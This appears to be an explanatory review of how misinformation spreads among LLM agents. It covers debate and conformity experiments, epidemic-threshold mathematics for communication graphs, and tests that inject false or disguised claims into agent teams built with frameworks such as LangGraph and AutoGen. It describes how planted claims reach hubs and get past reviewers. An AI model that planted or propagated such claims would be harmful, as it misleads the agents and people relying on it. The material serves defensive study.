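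With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a simple vote among separate copies. On ETHICS it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the debate was decided by vote. Two uninformed agents can outvote a misinformed one, but in a debate they sometimes adopt its answer before the vote. When two or three agents were misinformed, debate helped GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, by up to 24 points under voting and 29 under consensus. Llama 3.3 benefited only in some cases.

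Becker and colleagues then measured how often agents adopted each other's answers. They used debates in which one agent had read the false passage and gave the intended wrong answer in the first turn. For each uninformed agent that disagreed with that agent, they checked whether it held the wrong answer in the second turn. They did the same for disagreements between two uninformed agents. The table shows how often (in percent) uninformed agents disagreed with each source in the first turn, and how often those that disagreed had adopted the source's answer by the second turn.

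| Model and task | Disagreed with misinformed agent | Then adopted its answer | Disagreed with uninformed peer | Then adopted its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, CWQ | 81 | 32 | 38 | 39 |
| Llama 3.3, ETHICS | 75 | 23 | 8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3, WinoGrande | 50 | 22 | 8 | 44 |
| GLM-4.7, CWQ | 85 | 10 | 39 | 26 |
| GLM-4.7, ETHICS | 71 | 25 | 17 | 48 |
| GLM-4.7, WinoGrande | 53 | 18 | 15 | 47 |
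| GPT-OSS, CWQ | 93 | 10 | 16 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS, ETHICS | 76 | 20 | 7 | 50 |
| GPT-OSS, WinoGrande | 71 | 28 | 7 | 71 |

In all nine rows, agents were less likely to switch to the misinformed agent's answer than to an uninformed peer's, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. From the second turn to the third, there was no clear difference.

The misinformed agent still caused more switches because the other agents disagreed with it much more often. With GPT-OSS on WinoGrande, the misinformed agent had two uninformed listeners, each of which disagreed with it 71% of the time and switched in 28% of those cases. That gives 2 × 0.71 × 0.28, or about 0.40 switches per debate. The uninformed peer had only one uninformed listener, which disagreed 7% of the time and switched in 71% of those cases, giving about 0.05 switches per debate. Part of the gap comes from the number of listeners,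 and the rest from disagreement being ten times as common.

Listeners also adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last in a turn (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%), possibly because the other agents had already heard the first speaker before answering, so those who still disagreed were the ones it had failed to convince. Speaking last also gave a misinformed agent the final decision under consensus. This is the main reason voting was safer with one misinformed agent, by 6 to 13 points on ETHICS for all three models and on WinoGrande for GPT-OSS.

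True information spread more easily than false information on WinoGrande. One agent with a true passage gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of informing all three agents, while one agent with a false passage caused 25% to 28% of the harm of misinforming all three.

Becker and colleagues also tried two defences. The first, a sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable, raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task when all three agents were misinformed, by up to 18 points under voting. It did no measurable harm when the passage was true. The second, an extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, never raised accuracy.

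These figures probably overstate how often agents adopt ordinary false claims. The debates used only passages that two other language models had judged misleading, and on the two-choice tasks such passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as the other passages did.

### Spread or ordinary conformity?

Agents in a debate often change their answers even when nobody has planted a false claim. Becker and colleagues report switch rates of 29% to 83% between the first two turns of debates in which no agent had read a false passage. Suppose an experimenter plants a false claim in one agent, and a fifth of the agents that disagreed with it adopt the claim in the next turn. An experimenter who doesn't measure how often agents switch without a planted claim may attribute to the false claim switches that any disagreement would have caused.

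A group can also agree on a false claim without the claim spreading between agents. Three agents running on the same model may all make the same mistake independently. The vote among separate copies measures how often this happens, because those copies never communicate.

The comparison with an uninformed peer is flawed because an uninformed peer that disagrees usually has the right answer, and agents may switch for that reason. A fairer test would compare the misinformed agent with an uninformed one that reached a wrong answer by itself. There are also few disagreements between uninformed agents, only about 20 for GPT-OSS on WinoGrande. So the evidence that agents resist misinformed peers more than uninformed ones is fairly weak. The evidence that agents find misinformed peers especially convincing is even weaker, since no row of the table supports it.

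The false answers did spread, whatever the cause, and a claim adopted out of conformity can do as much damage as one adopted out of conviction, but the cause matters for modelling. If agents mostly give way simply because others disagree, the adoption probability depends more on the language model and the debate format than on the claim, and making agents more stubborn will also slow the spread of corrections.

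### Groups that all agree

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) measures adoption under much heavier pressure with a benchmark called BenchForm, in which an agent answers a multiple-choice question after six others have given the same answer. When the six were wrong, GPT-4o abandoned 24% of the correct answers it had given alone, Llama 3.1 405B abandoned 10%, and Qwen2-7B abandoned 95%.

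BenchForm also includes groups that give the right answer. With these groups, Qwen2-7B corrected 99% of its own mistakes, so it followed the group almost regardless of the answer. The larger Qwen2-72B corrected 56% of its mistakes and abandoned only 29% of its right answers when the group was wrong, which suggests that it took some account of what the group said.

The group's record also mattered. When the six had answered correctly in earlier rounds, GPT-4o adopted their wrong answer more often, in 38% of cases. When the six had been wrong in earlier rounds and were now right, five leading models gave up their own correct answers 47% of the time on average. Agents can evidently distrust a source enough to reject a true claim they would have made themselves.

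When one of the six agents dissented, Qwen2-72B followed the trusted group into error about 40% of the time, up from about 30%. In people, a single dissenter usually makes it easier to resist a group. An agent's own account is also a poor guide to where it got a claim. When Weng and colleagues asked agents that had conformed to explain their answers, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260.

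*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such errors last. Its benchmark, MANBENCH, has 4,838 questions and is inspired by the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. A group of agents argues for a wrong answer and supplies invented evidence. The tested agent then answers either immediately or in a new conversation, where it sees only a summary of the group's conclusion. Xu and colleagues count the questions that the agent answered correctly alone but now gets wrong.

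For GPT-5, the share fell from 27% when measured immediately to 3% with the summary. For Claude 4 Sonnet it fell only from 15% to 11%, and for Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 62% to 85%. Summarising a conversation can therefore remove a false claim or entrench it, depending on the model.

Xu and colleagues also used groups in which agents played set roles, such as an expert who endorses the false answer and a doubter who is gradually won over. These groups were more persuasive for most models, and more than doubled Claude 4 Sonnet's immediate rate, to 35%. Xu and colleagues report that the share of right answers GPT-5 lost fell from 31% to 1.7% with the summary, but this does not fit their other figures. GPT-5 got 17.6% of questions wrong when answering alone, so losing 1.7% of its right answers could raise its error rate to 19% at most, but they report 39%.

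Group size had less effect than simple contagion would predict. With GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one agent arguing for the wrong answer misled the tested agent about 37% of the time, and seven agents did so about 56% of the time. If each agent had an independent 37% chance of success, seven would succeed 96% of the time. The results also show no sign of a sharp threshold. A better explanation would be that the models give way easily on some questions and hardly at all on others, however many agents insist. In groups with set roles, the effect declined beyond six agents. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large coordinated group looks suspicious, though the mix of roles also changed with group size.

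Telling GPT-4o to start from its own knowledge reduced its immediate adoption rate from 46% to 18%. Training was riskier. After Llama was trained only to resist false accounts, it gave wrong answers to 38.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly when every other agent gave the right answer. Adding examples of accepting good advice to the training reduced this to 1.1%.

In both benchmarks, the experiment ends before any other agent reads the tested agent's answer. The results therefore measure adoption but not onward spread. Because the whole group usually agrees from the start, the results apply to claims that are already common. The chance of adoption may be very different when only one agent holds the claim.

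### Measuring influence without following a claim

Some researchers measure how agents influence one another without following any particular claim. In *The Contagion Tensor*, Liu (2026) sorts agents' answers into categories, measures how unevenly they are distributed, and divides this by the same measure for isolated agents. A ratio of 1 means the answers are equally uneven in both groups.

Liu's first results show how easily an experiment's design can produce the effect being measured. In a computer simulation, agents that exchanged images had an average ratio of 1.40. The ratio fell to 0.87 when Liu switched off a part of the program that shifted the agents' answers whenever they handled images. An earlier claim that network connections amplify influence also failed, because connected agents did not differ significantly from isolated ones (p = 0.59). Liu lists which claims have support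 from real models, and had tested five of eleven conditions with such models.

Liu states that the ratio measures how strongly outputs are coupled, not what they contain. So it cannot distinguish a spreading bias from a useful range of views, or show that any agent adopted a false claim. The real models in these tests answered questions about gender stereotypes.

The results are limited even as evidence of influence, because "communication" meant that a program periodically mixed each agent's distribution with 30% of the group average. If the agents already give similar answers, this mixing changes almost nothing, however persuadable they are. With identical prompts and text only, the ratio was 0.998 for DeepSeek-Chat and 1.017 for GPT-4o-mini. Agents with different personas had a ratio of 0.88, which averaging alone could produce.

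The largest effect with a real model was 1.72, for GPT-4o-mini agents that saw images, but Liu compared them with isolated agents that read text. In the simulation, isolated agents with images also scored about 1.5, so the images may have changed the answers without any communication. Testing isolated GPT-4o-mini agents on the same images would show whether they did.

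## When a claim grows in a network: the threshold and what it depends on

The communication graph largely determines how many agents each adopter exposes to a false claim. When one agent writes to fifty others and another writes to none, the average number of links can be a poor guide to the threshold.

### The spectral radius of a graph

An adjacency matrix A represents a communication graph as a square table with a row and a column for every agent. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if agent j can send to agent i, and 0 if it can't. If agent 2 exchanges messages with agents 1 and 3, which have no link to each other, the rows of A are (0 1 0), (1 0 1) and (0 1 0).

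Multiplying A by a list of which agents hold the claim gives the number of exposures each agent receives. If only agent 2 holds it, the list is (0, 1, 0) and the product is (1, 0, 1), so agents 1 and 3 receive one exposure each. If every exposure produced a new copy of the claim, a second multiplication would give (0, 2, 0) and a third (2, 0, 2). The number of copies would double every two steps, an average factor of √2 per step. This long-run growth factor is the spectral radius of the graph, written ρ, and equals the largest eigenvalue of A.

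The same counting works for larger graphs. In a cycle, each agent has two neighbours, so every copy produces two more and ρ = 2. In a complete graph, where all n agents exchange messages, ρ = n − 1. In a star, a hub exchanges messages with m leaves, which have no other links. One copy at the hub becomes m copies at the leaves, and each leaf sends one back, which makes m copies at the hub after two steps. This is growth by a factor of √m per step, so the spectral radius ρ is √m. A star with 100 leaves has ρ = 10, five times that of a cycle, although its agents average slightly fewer than two links each.

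To turn this into a threshold, let β be the rate at which an adopter converts each susceptible neighbour and γ the rate at which adopters drop the claim and become susceptible again. (In the SIR model above, β covered all of an individual's contacts. Here it applies to a single link.) While the claim is rare, the probability xi that agent i has adopted it follows

dxi/dt = β(Ai1x1 + Ai2x2 + …) − γxi

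The sum in brackets can grow by a factor of up to ρ, so the claim grows if βρ > γ, or

β/γ > 1/ρ

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) traces this result to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti and others. If β/γ is 0.2, the reproduction number βρ/γ is 0.4 on a cycle, 1.8 on a complete graph of ten agents and 2 on a star with 100 leaves.

### Why hubs lower the threshold

A hub can sustain a claim by catching it again from agents it has passed it to. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) explain in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* that a hub with k neighbours can keep an infection going in its own neighbourhood once β/γ exceeds 1/√k, whatever the rest of the network looks like. The infection then spreads outwards. If a coordinating agent exchanges messages with 400 workers, the threshold for β/γ is at most about 0.05, even if the workers never talk to one another.

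*Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks* (2012) confirmed in simulations of star networks that the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of leaves, but found it to be about 1.5 times higher than the formula gives. Hubs also gave an advantage in a related setting. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used stubborn agents to overturn an established naming convention. On the most uneven network, the stubborn agents had to make up 3% of the population when placed at the hubs and 16% when placed at random.

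All this depends on the hub being able to adopt the claim more than once. Prakash and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, argued that the largest eigenvalue determines the threshold for every published model of virus spread, including those with lifelong immunity. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras tested this on one such model, SIR, using networks of several sizes. The eigenvalue formula predicted thresholds between 0.057 and 0.112, while an older formula based only on how many links each node has predicted 0.31, and the simulations agreed much better with 0.31. A hub that recovers for good can spread the infection only once. By the same reasoning, a coordinating agent that keeps its corrections should be much less dangerous than one that loses them when a session ends.

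When infection leaves lasting immunity, the formula is better at ruling out large outbreaks than at predicting them. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié's *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* studies a model in which each infected node gets one chance to infect each neighbour, with probability b, and then becomes immune. If all nodes have the same number of links and bρ is below 1, one initial case leads to at most 1/(1 − bρ) cases on average, counting itself. But a value above 1 does not guarantee a large outbreak. On a long cycle, ρ is 2, so b = 0.9 gives bρ = 1.8, but the infection reaches only 19 nodes on average because each newly infected node has only one neighbour left to infect.

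The starting point can matter as much as the threshold. In a star network with 10,000 leaves and b = 0.005, bρ is 0.5. An infection that starts at the hub reaches 50 leaves on average. One that starts at a leaf can spread only through the hub, which it has a 1 in 200 chance of infecting.

In a graph without loops, the spectral radius doesn't measure how far a claim can spread. In the earlier example of a log with one writer and a hundred readers, no claim can return to where it came from, so ρ and the reproduction number are both 0, but one false entry can still mislead every reader. The same is true of a pipeline in which each agent passes its work to the next. A developer can use the threshold to determine whether a claim can sustain itself by circulating, but not to rule out a good deal of damage from a claim that doesn't circulate.

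Measuring spread in one part of a network and applying the result to the rest can also mislead. Brauer (2017) reports in *Mathematical epidemiology* that early estimates of the reproduction number of SARS ranged from 2.2 to 3.6 and implied at least 30,000 cases in China within four months, but fewer than 800 were reported in that time. The estimates came from hospitals and crowded apartment complexes, where the disease spread unusually well. A developer who measures how a claim spreads in a busy group chat could similarly overestimate its spread through a whole agent system.

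### A model with three kinds of correction

Niu and colleagues build correction into a network model with the four states described earlier: susceptible, exposed, infectious and corrected. Agents move between them at these rates:

| Rate | Move | Event |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Susceptible to exposed | The claim arrives from an agent that has adopted it |
| σ | Exposed to infectious | The agent adopts the claim |
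| r | Exposed to corrected | The agent rejects the claim before passing it on |
| γ | Infectious to corrected | A correction reaches an agent that has adopted the claim |
| v | Susceptible to corrected | The agent verifies the fact before it meets the false claim |
| ω | Corrected to susceptible | The agent loses the correction |

Niu and colleagues write the rejection rate as the Greek letter nu (ν), which is hard to tell from their v for advance verification, so r replaces it here. Write s, e, x and c for the probabilities that an agent is susceptible, exposed, infectious or corrected. Then

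ds/dt = −λs − vs + ωc

de/dt = λs − (σ + r)e

dx/dt = σe − γx

dc/dt = re + γx + vs − ωc

Each agent has its own copy of these equations, and the rates may differ between agents. The exposure rate λ links the copies. For agent i, it is λi = Ti1x1 + Ti2x2 + …, where Tij is the rate at which agent j exposes agent i while j is infectious.

The reproduction number is the spectral radius of a next-generation matrix. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2009), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, define the matrix's entry in row i and column j as the expected number of new cases of type i that one new case of type j causes. They encourage modellers to construct the entries by following a case through its life, which also works here.

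Suppose agent j has just adopted the claim. It stays infectious for an average time of 1/γj, during which it exposes agent i Tij/γj times. An exposure has an effect only if agent i is susceptible. Before the claim appears, agents verify the fact and lose the correction at rates that balance, so vs = ωc. Since s + c = 1 at that point, the probability that agent i is susceptible is

s0 = ω/(v + ω)

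Once exposed, the agent either adopts the claim or rejects it, and adoption comes first with probability σ/(σ + r). Multiplying the three factors gives the matrix entry

Kij = [ω/(v + ω)] × [σ/(σ + r)] × Tij/γj

where v, ω, σ and r are the rates of agent i, the one that receives the claim.

The formal method reaches the same result by sorting the equations for exposed and infectious agents into two matrices, F for new exposures and V for everything that happens afterwards. Van den Driessche (2017), in *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models*, works through an infection with the same structure. If all agents are alike and T is an adopter's total exposure rate, then, with a semicolon between rows,

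F = (0, s0T; 0, 0) and V = (σ + r, 0; −σ, γ)

The inverse of V contains the average times an agent will spend in each state. An agent that has just been exposed will spend an average time of σ/((σ + r)γ) in the infectious state, counting agents that never become infectious. While infectious, it causes new exposures at rate s0T. Multiplying this rate by the average time gives s0Tσ/((σ + r)γ), which is the top-left entry of FV⁻¹ and the reproduction number.

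On a network where all agents have the same rates and all links carry the same traffic, this becomes

R = qτρ

Here q = s0σ/(σ + r) is the susceptibility, the probability that an exposure leads to adoption, and τ is the number of times an adopter exposes each neighbour before a correction reaches it.

Each kind of correction changes a different factor. Verifying facts in advance lowers s0, but by how much depends on how long agents remember the correction. If an agent verifies a fact as often as it loses the correction (v = ω), R falls by half. If it loses the correction ten times as fast as it verifies, R falls by only 9%. Rejecting the claim before passing it on lowers σ/(σ + r), and halves R when exposed agents are as likely to reject the claim as to adopt it. Correcting agents after they have adopted the claim shortens the time they spend spreading it, so doubling γ halves R.

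If no agents verify in advance, R does not depend on ω, the rate at which agents lose corrections. While a claim is rare, it seldom reaches an agent that has already rejected it, so forgetting corrections has little effect on its early spread. Forgetting matters later, when many agents have been corrected and could become susceptible again.

The derivation treats the states of neighbouring agents as independent, so it overestimates how easily a claim spreads on sparse graphs. An agent usually gets the claim from a neighbour that still has it or has just received a correction, so the link back to that neighbour is of little use for spreading the claim. This affects one of an agent's two links on a cycle, but only one in sixteen when each agent has sixteen links.

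A more serious limitation is the assumption that each exposure acts independently, as in simple contagion. If agents adopt a claim only after two neighbours have done so, a single adopter converts nobody and the reproduction number is zero, but two adjacent adopters can spread the claim around the whole ring described in the previous section. Van den Driessche warns that in some disease models, too, an infection can persist below the threshold if it starts with enough cases. The equations of Niu and colleagues rule this out because the susceptible share can't stay above s0, but it may happen among agents that respond to agreement between their neighbours. This would benefit someone who plants a claim in eleven places at once, as in the Apollo-9 demonstration.

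### Links for accuracy, links for contagion

R grows with ρ, so the safest network would have no links. But links can also give agents information they lack, and Niu and colleagues represent this benefit with a majority vote. Each agent has its own answer to a question and receives one from each of its d neighbours. All d + 1 answers are independent and have the same probability p of being right. The agent adopts the majority answer and breaks ties at random.

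In their worked example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and need to reach 90% by voting. Two links per agent give three votes, which are right 72% of the time. Fifteen links give 89%, and sixteen give just over 90%, so sixteen is the minimum. (An odd number of links is never better than the even number below it, because the extra vote only creates ties.)

More links also help a false claim spread. In any graph with two-way links, the spectral radius is at least the average number of links per agent, which is at least the smallest number any agent has. So if every agent needs at least k links for accuracy, R can't be lower than qτk. A graph in which every agent has exactly k links reaches this minimum. Once every agent has k links, adding more only increases the risk.

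Niu and colleagues set τ at 0.12 exposures per link and consider three levels of susceptibility. The table gives the results of their formulas for graphs in which all 32 agents have the same number of links.

| Links per agent | Accuracy of majority vote | R at q = 1/6 | R at q = 1/3 | R at q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 87% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
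| 16 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 24 | 94% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 31 | 96% | 0.62 | 1.24 | 2.48 |

At the lowest susceptibility, even the complete graph stays below the threshold, so a developer can add as many links as the accuracy target requires. At q = 1/3, graphs with 16 to 24 links meet the target and stay below the threshold. At q = 2/3, every graph that meets the target is above the threshold. A graph can satisfy both conditions only when q is below 0.52, the value at which 16 links, the fewest that meet the accuracy target, give R = 1.

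The impossible case counts as impossible only because the accuracy target is a strict cut-off. With q = 2/3 and twelve links per agent, R is 0.96 and the majority is right 87% of the time, three percentage points below the target. Many developers would accept that shortfall in exchange for containing false claims.

The assumption that votes are independent is harder to accept, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also reports that 28 language models voting on four tasks often made errors on the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective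 Votes* (2026) reports the same problem among models that judge other models' work, with nine judges providing the equivalent of two independent votes.

Shared errors change the trade-off because they limit the accuracy that links can achieve. If all the agents share the same misconception on 15% of questions, a majority vote can be right at most 85% of the time. Adding links would still raise R, but it could not bring accuracy up to the 90% target.

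The model leaves out one way to avoid the trade-off, which is for agents to send their answers to a vote-counting program without first reading one another's answers. In the example, this would give about 96% accuracy with no links between agents, provided the program returned only the final answer. In the debates that Becker and colleagues ran, a simple vote among separate copies did at least as well as discussion when one agent of three was misinformed. So the trade-off applies mainly to systems whose agents need one another's evidence or partial work, and a majority vote is a poor measure of what those agents gain from sharing it.

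In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that groups of agents answered questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, most accurately when their graphs were moderately sparse. They recommend dense links around accurate agents and sparse links around error-prone ones. In Niu and colleagues' model, by contrast, all agents are equally accurate, and R is lowest when they all have the same number of links. Shen, Liu and colleagues' approach also requires the developer to know which agents are accurate, and when a usually accurate agent is wrong, its many links can spread the error to more agents.

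### When each sender has a fixed budget

So far, each added link has brought added exposure. Suppose instead that an adopter can cause only b exposures in total, however many neighbours it has. With ten neighbours, each receives b/10, and with twenty, b/20. Each exposure leads to adoption with probability q, so one adopter causes qb new adoptions on average, and

R = qb

on every graph in which each agent has someone to send to. In matrix terms, dividing each column of A by the sender's number of links makes every column add up to 1, and the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is always 1. The number of links no longer affects the threshold, and hubs don't lower it either.

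Epidemiologists already knew that the threshold depends on how many contacts an infected individual makes per time step. *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (Gómez, Arenas and colleagues, 2009) models diseases with different values of this number. With one contact per step, the threshold is the same on every network. If infected individuals contact all their neighbours, the threshold depends on the network's structure, as in the standard model. On a network of 3,618 airports, the threshold changed greatly as the number of contacts varied between these extremes.

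Which version applies depends on how agents communicate. In a group chat, every member receives each message in full, so each new member adds an exposure. An agent that hands each finished task to one colleague creates a roughly fixed number of exposures, because with more colleagues to choose from, each gets fewer tasks. A limit on reading has the same effect. If every agent reads twenty messages a day, chosen at random from those its neighbours send, an agent with more neighbours reads fewer messages from each, so R again doesn't depend on the number of links.

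A developer may therefore be able to contain a claim without removing links, by limiting how many messages agents send or read. But messages also carry true information, and the majority-vote calculation assumes that an agent hears from all its neighbours. When the number of messages is fixed, adding links does not increase contagion, partly because each link then carries fewer messages, both true and false.

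### Testing the threshold in simulations

Niu and colleagues simulated their model on networks of 32 agents with 8 to 30 links per agent. They combined seven link counts with the three levels of susceptibility and the two versions of exposure, which set either 0.12 exposures per link or a total of 1.8 per adopter. They ran each of the 42 combinations 500 times, for a total of 21,000 runs. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven different agents adopted the claim.

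When exposure per link was fixed, outbreaks generally became more common as the number of links rose. At q = 1/3, the share of runs with an outbreak rose from 4.6% with 16 links (R = 0.64) to 19.6% with 30 links (R = 1.2). At q = 2/3, it rose from 26.6% (R = 1.28) to 58.4% (R = 2.4) for the same increase in links.

These figures fit the SIR model's rule that a chain starting with one case avoids dying out early with probability 1 − 1/R. For R = 2.4 the rule gives 58%, almost exactly the simulated figure. For R = 1.2 and 1.28 it gives 17% and 22%, a little below the simulations, perhaps because a chain can reach seven agents and still die out soon after. With so few agents, the chance of wide spread rises gradually around R = 1, so a claim just below the threshold sometimes spreads widely and one just above it usually doesn't.

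With a fixed budget, R was 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 depending on susceptibility, regardless of the number of links. The frequency of outbreaks still varied across the seven link counts, from 15.8% to 28.2% at R = 1.2. So density can affect how far a claim spreads in a small network even when it doesn't affect the threshold.

The simulated agents were entries in a program that followed the epidemic model's rules. The runs test whether the threshold summarizes those rules well in a small network, but they can't show whether language models behave that way.

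### A test with grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues then ran a small experiment with a real model. Six copies of grok-4.3, without memory of earlier tasks, answered two-choice questions about invented situations, so the model couldn't know the answers from training. Each copy was linked to two others in a cycle, four others in a denser ring, or all five others in a complete graph.

In each of 36 tasks, the experimenters made one agent the source of a false answer. Each of the other agents had a private source that gave the right answer and was labelled with a reliability. The experimenters assigned the six positions in the network reliabilities of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90, and rotated these values and the position of the false source so that every combination occurred once. A false report from another agent always had a labelled reliability of 0.80.

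An agent answered once, when the claim first reached it. If it gave the false answer, it passed the claim on in the next round. If it gave the right answer, it counted as corrected, and if it answered "unsure", it counted as exposed. All 36 tasks ran for one round on each graph, and 12 of them continued until the claim stopped spreading.

| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the claim from the source, on average | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted it (12 tasks) |
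|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

When the source had more links, more neighbours adopted the claim because more were exposed to it, but the share that adopted it stayed the same. The model predicts this when each link carries a fixed amount of exposure.

However, grok-4.3 followed the reliability labels in all 420 of its decisions. It adopted the false answer when its private source was rated 0.74 or 0.78, answered "unsure" at 0.80, and kept the right answer at the three higher ratings. Two of the six ratings led to adoption, so once the rotation had balanced the positions, a third of exposed neighbours were bound to adopt the claim. Multiplying one third by two, four and five links gives the first column of results.

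The last column also follows from the labels. Only the two agents with the lowest ratings could adopt the claim, and on the two denser graphs it always reached them. The results therefore level off at 33% because the experimenters had made two of the six agents persuadable. If the six ratings are in order around the cycle, the two persuadable agents are neighbours, and the claim misses both of them when it starts among the agents rated 0.82 and 0.86. Averaging over the starting positions gives 20%, as in the experiment.

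Anyone who knew that the model would obey the labels could have calculated these averages in advance. Niu and colleagues call the experiment a controlled test of instruction-following and note that it gives no evidence that an intermediate number of links is best. It confirms that more links cause more adoptions when the chance of adoption per exposure is fixed. Measuring how gullible grok-4.3 is would require removing the labels and letting the agents judge ordinary claims on their merits.

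Becker and colleagues' debates come closer to that. They measured adoption rates of 10% to 32% for misinformed agents' answers. If an adopter exposes each neighbour once, R would reach 1 at about ten links per agent for the lowest rate and about three for the highest. Those rates are probably too high for ordinary false claims, which would then need more links to keep growing.

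## Chains, hubs and dense groups in experiments

The most direct way to study spread is to put one error into a working team of agents and count how many agents repeat it. Xie and colleagues did this with six software frameworks for building teams of agents. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents work in a fixed order, so the graph is a chain. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a supervisor gives tasks to workers and collects the results, so the graph is a star. In AutoGen and CAMEL, every agent reads a shared conversation, so the graph is complete.

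### One error in six frameworks

The teams had three or four agents with roles such as architect, coder and reviewer. Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of the agent that received work first. At each step, they recorded the share of agents that had adopted the notice.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. The error spread one agent at a time along the chains. In the stars, it spread to all the workers once the supervisor had it, and in the shared conversations it reached everyone within three steps. Several teams included a reviewer, but the reviewers did not reliably stop the error.

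The error began in the first agent's instructions, which language models generally give more weight than anything they read later. That agent was therefore likely to accept it, and in a team of three only two others were left to persuade. A separate experiment delivered false claims in ordinary messages. Plainly stated claims almost never reached the team's final output, except in MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where they did so in 47% of runs. Disguised claims got through in most runs in every framework except CrewAI. The share of runs in which the same team passes on a false claim can therefore range from almost none to almost all, depending on the claim and where it enters.

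### Fitting an equation to the runs

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation for si(t), the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t:

si(t + 1) = (1 − δ)si(t) + (1 − si(t))fi(t)

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim, each of which drops it with probability δ per round. The second covers new adoptions. Here fi(t) is the probability that at least one of the agents whose output i reads persuades it, and each agent holding the claim does so with probability β per round. (In the threshold formulas above, β was a rate. Here it is a probability.)

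The table gives the values they fitted to the runs with disguised claims. The typical error is the square root of their mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Framework | Structure | Transmission β | Recovery δ | Typical error of fit | Runs with the claim in the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 0.985 | 0.002 | 1 | 96% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 0.593 | 0.000 | 22 | 94% |
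| LangGraph | Star | 0.470 | 0.000 | 18 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 0.220 | 0.020 | 22 | 42% |
| AutoGen | Complete | 0.363 | 0.002 | 17 | 99% |
| CAMEL | Complete | 0.270 | 0.010 | 15 | 100% |

The recovery rate is close to zero everywhere. Even at the highest value, 0.02, an adopter would keep the claim for 50 rounds on average and have less than a 10% chance of dropping it within five. Taken literally, these values mean agents almost never correct themselves or one another.

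The runs were poorly suited to detecting recovery, though. In a pipeline that runs once, each agent writes only once, so there is no way to see whether it would later have dropped the claim. Xie and colleagues also calibrated the equation on five agents that passed around a random codeword for five rounds, which gave the agents nothing to check or refute. Once all five had repeated the codeword, the researchers counted them as adopters for the rest of the trial, which ruled out any later recovery. Near-zero recovery therefore means that little correction showed up in short runs, and the experiments did not test what happens over weeks.

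When Xie and colleagues fitted the equation again to test a defence, they found recovery values (δ) of 0.08 for LangGraph and 0.10 for AutoGen without the defence, while β changed much less. For four AutoGen agents (ρ = 3), the reproduction number βρ/δ is about 540 in the first fit and 7.8 in the second. For LangGraph, it can't be calculated from the first fit because δ is zero. Xie and colleagues recommend checking whether βρ exceeds δ when δ is this small, and they call the ratio a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. Both fits put these two teams well above the threshold, but neither gives a usable estimate of how far above it they are.

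The fits are also less informative than they look. In the codeword calibration, an equation with two adjustable numbers was fitted to only four points on a curve. The equation gave every agent the same starting probability, the observed average after the first round, so it ignored where the claim started, which matters a great deal in a chain or a star.

### Errors that start at the hub

To test how an error's starting point affects its spread, Xie and colleagues placed the error with either the supervisor or one worker. An error that began with the supervisor reached 100% of agents in both star frameworks, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

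The worker figures are surprisingly low, given that a single adopter in a team of four already makes up 25%. Either the worker that received the error often did not adopt it, perhaps because the supervisor never gave that worker a task, or the researchers left that worker out of the count. In both cases, the supervisor rarely adopted the error.

The equation doesn't predict this. With LangGraph's fitted β of 0.47, a supervisor that read five messages from a misled worker would adopt the claim with probability 1 − 0.53⁵, or 96%. That β was fitted to different claims, which may explain part of the gap. Workers probably also follow their supervisor more readily than the supervisor follows them, and a single β cannot describe both directions.

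Suppose instead that each of m workers adopts a claim from the supervisor with probability b, and the supervisor adopts one from a worker with probability c. One copy at the supervisor leads on average to mb copies among the workers after one round and mbc copies back at the supervisor after two, so the growth factor per round is √(mbc). With three workers, b = 1 and c = 0.1, it is 0.55, compared with 1.73 if every message persuaded its reader. A sceptical supervisor greatly reduces circulation, but its own errors still reach every worker in one step.

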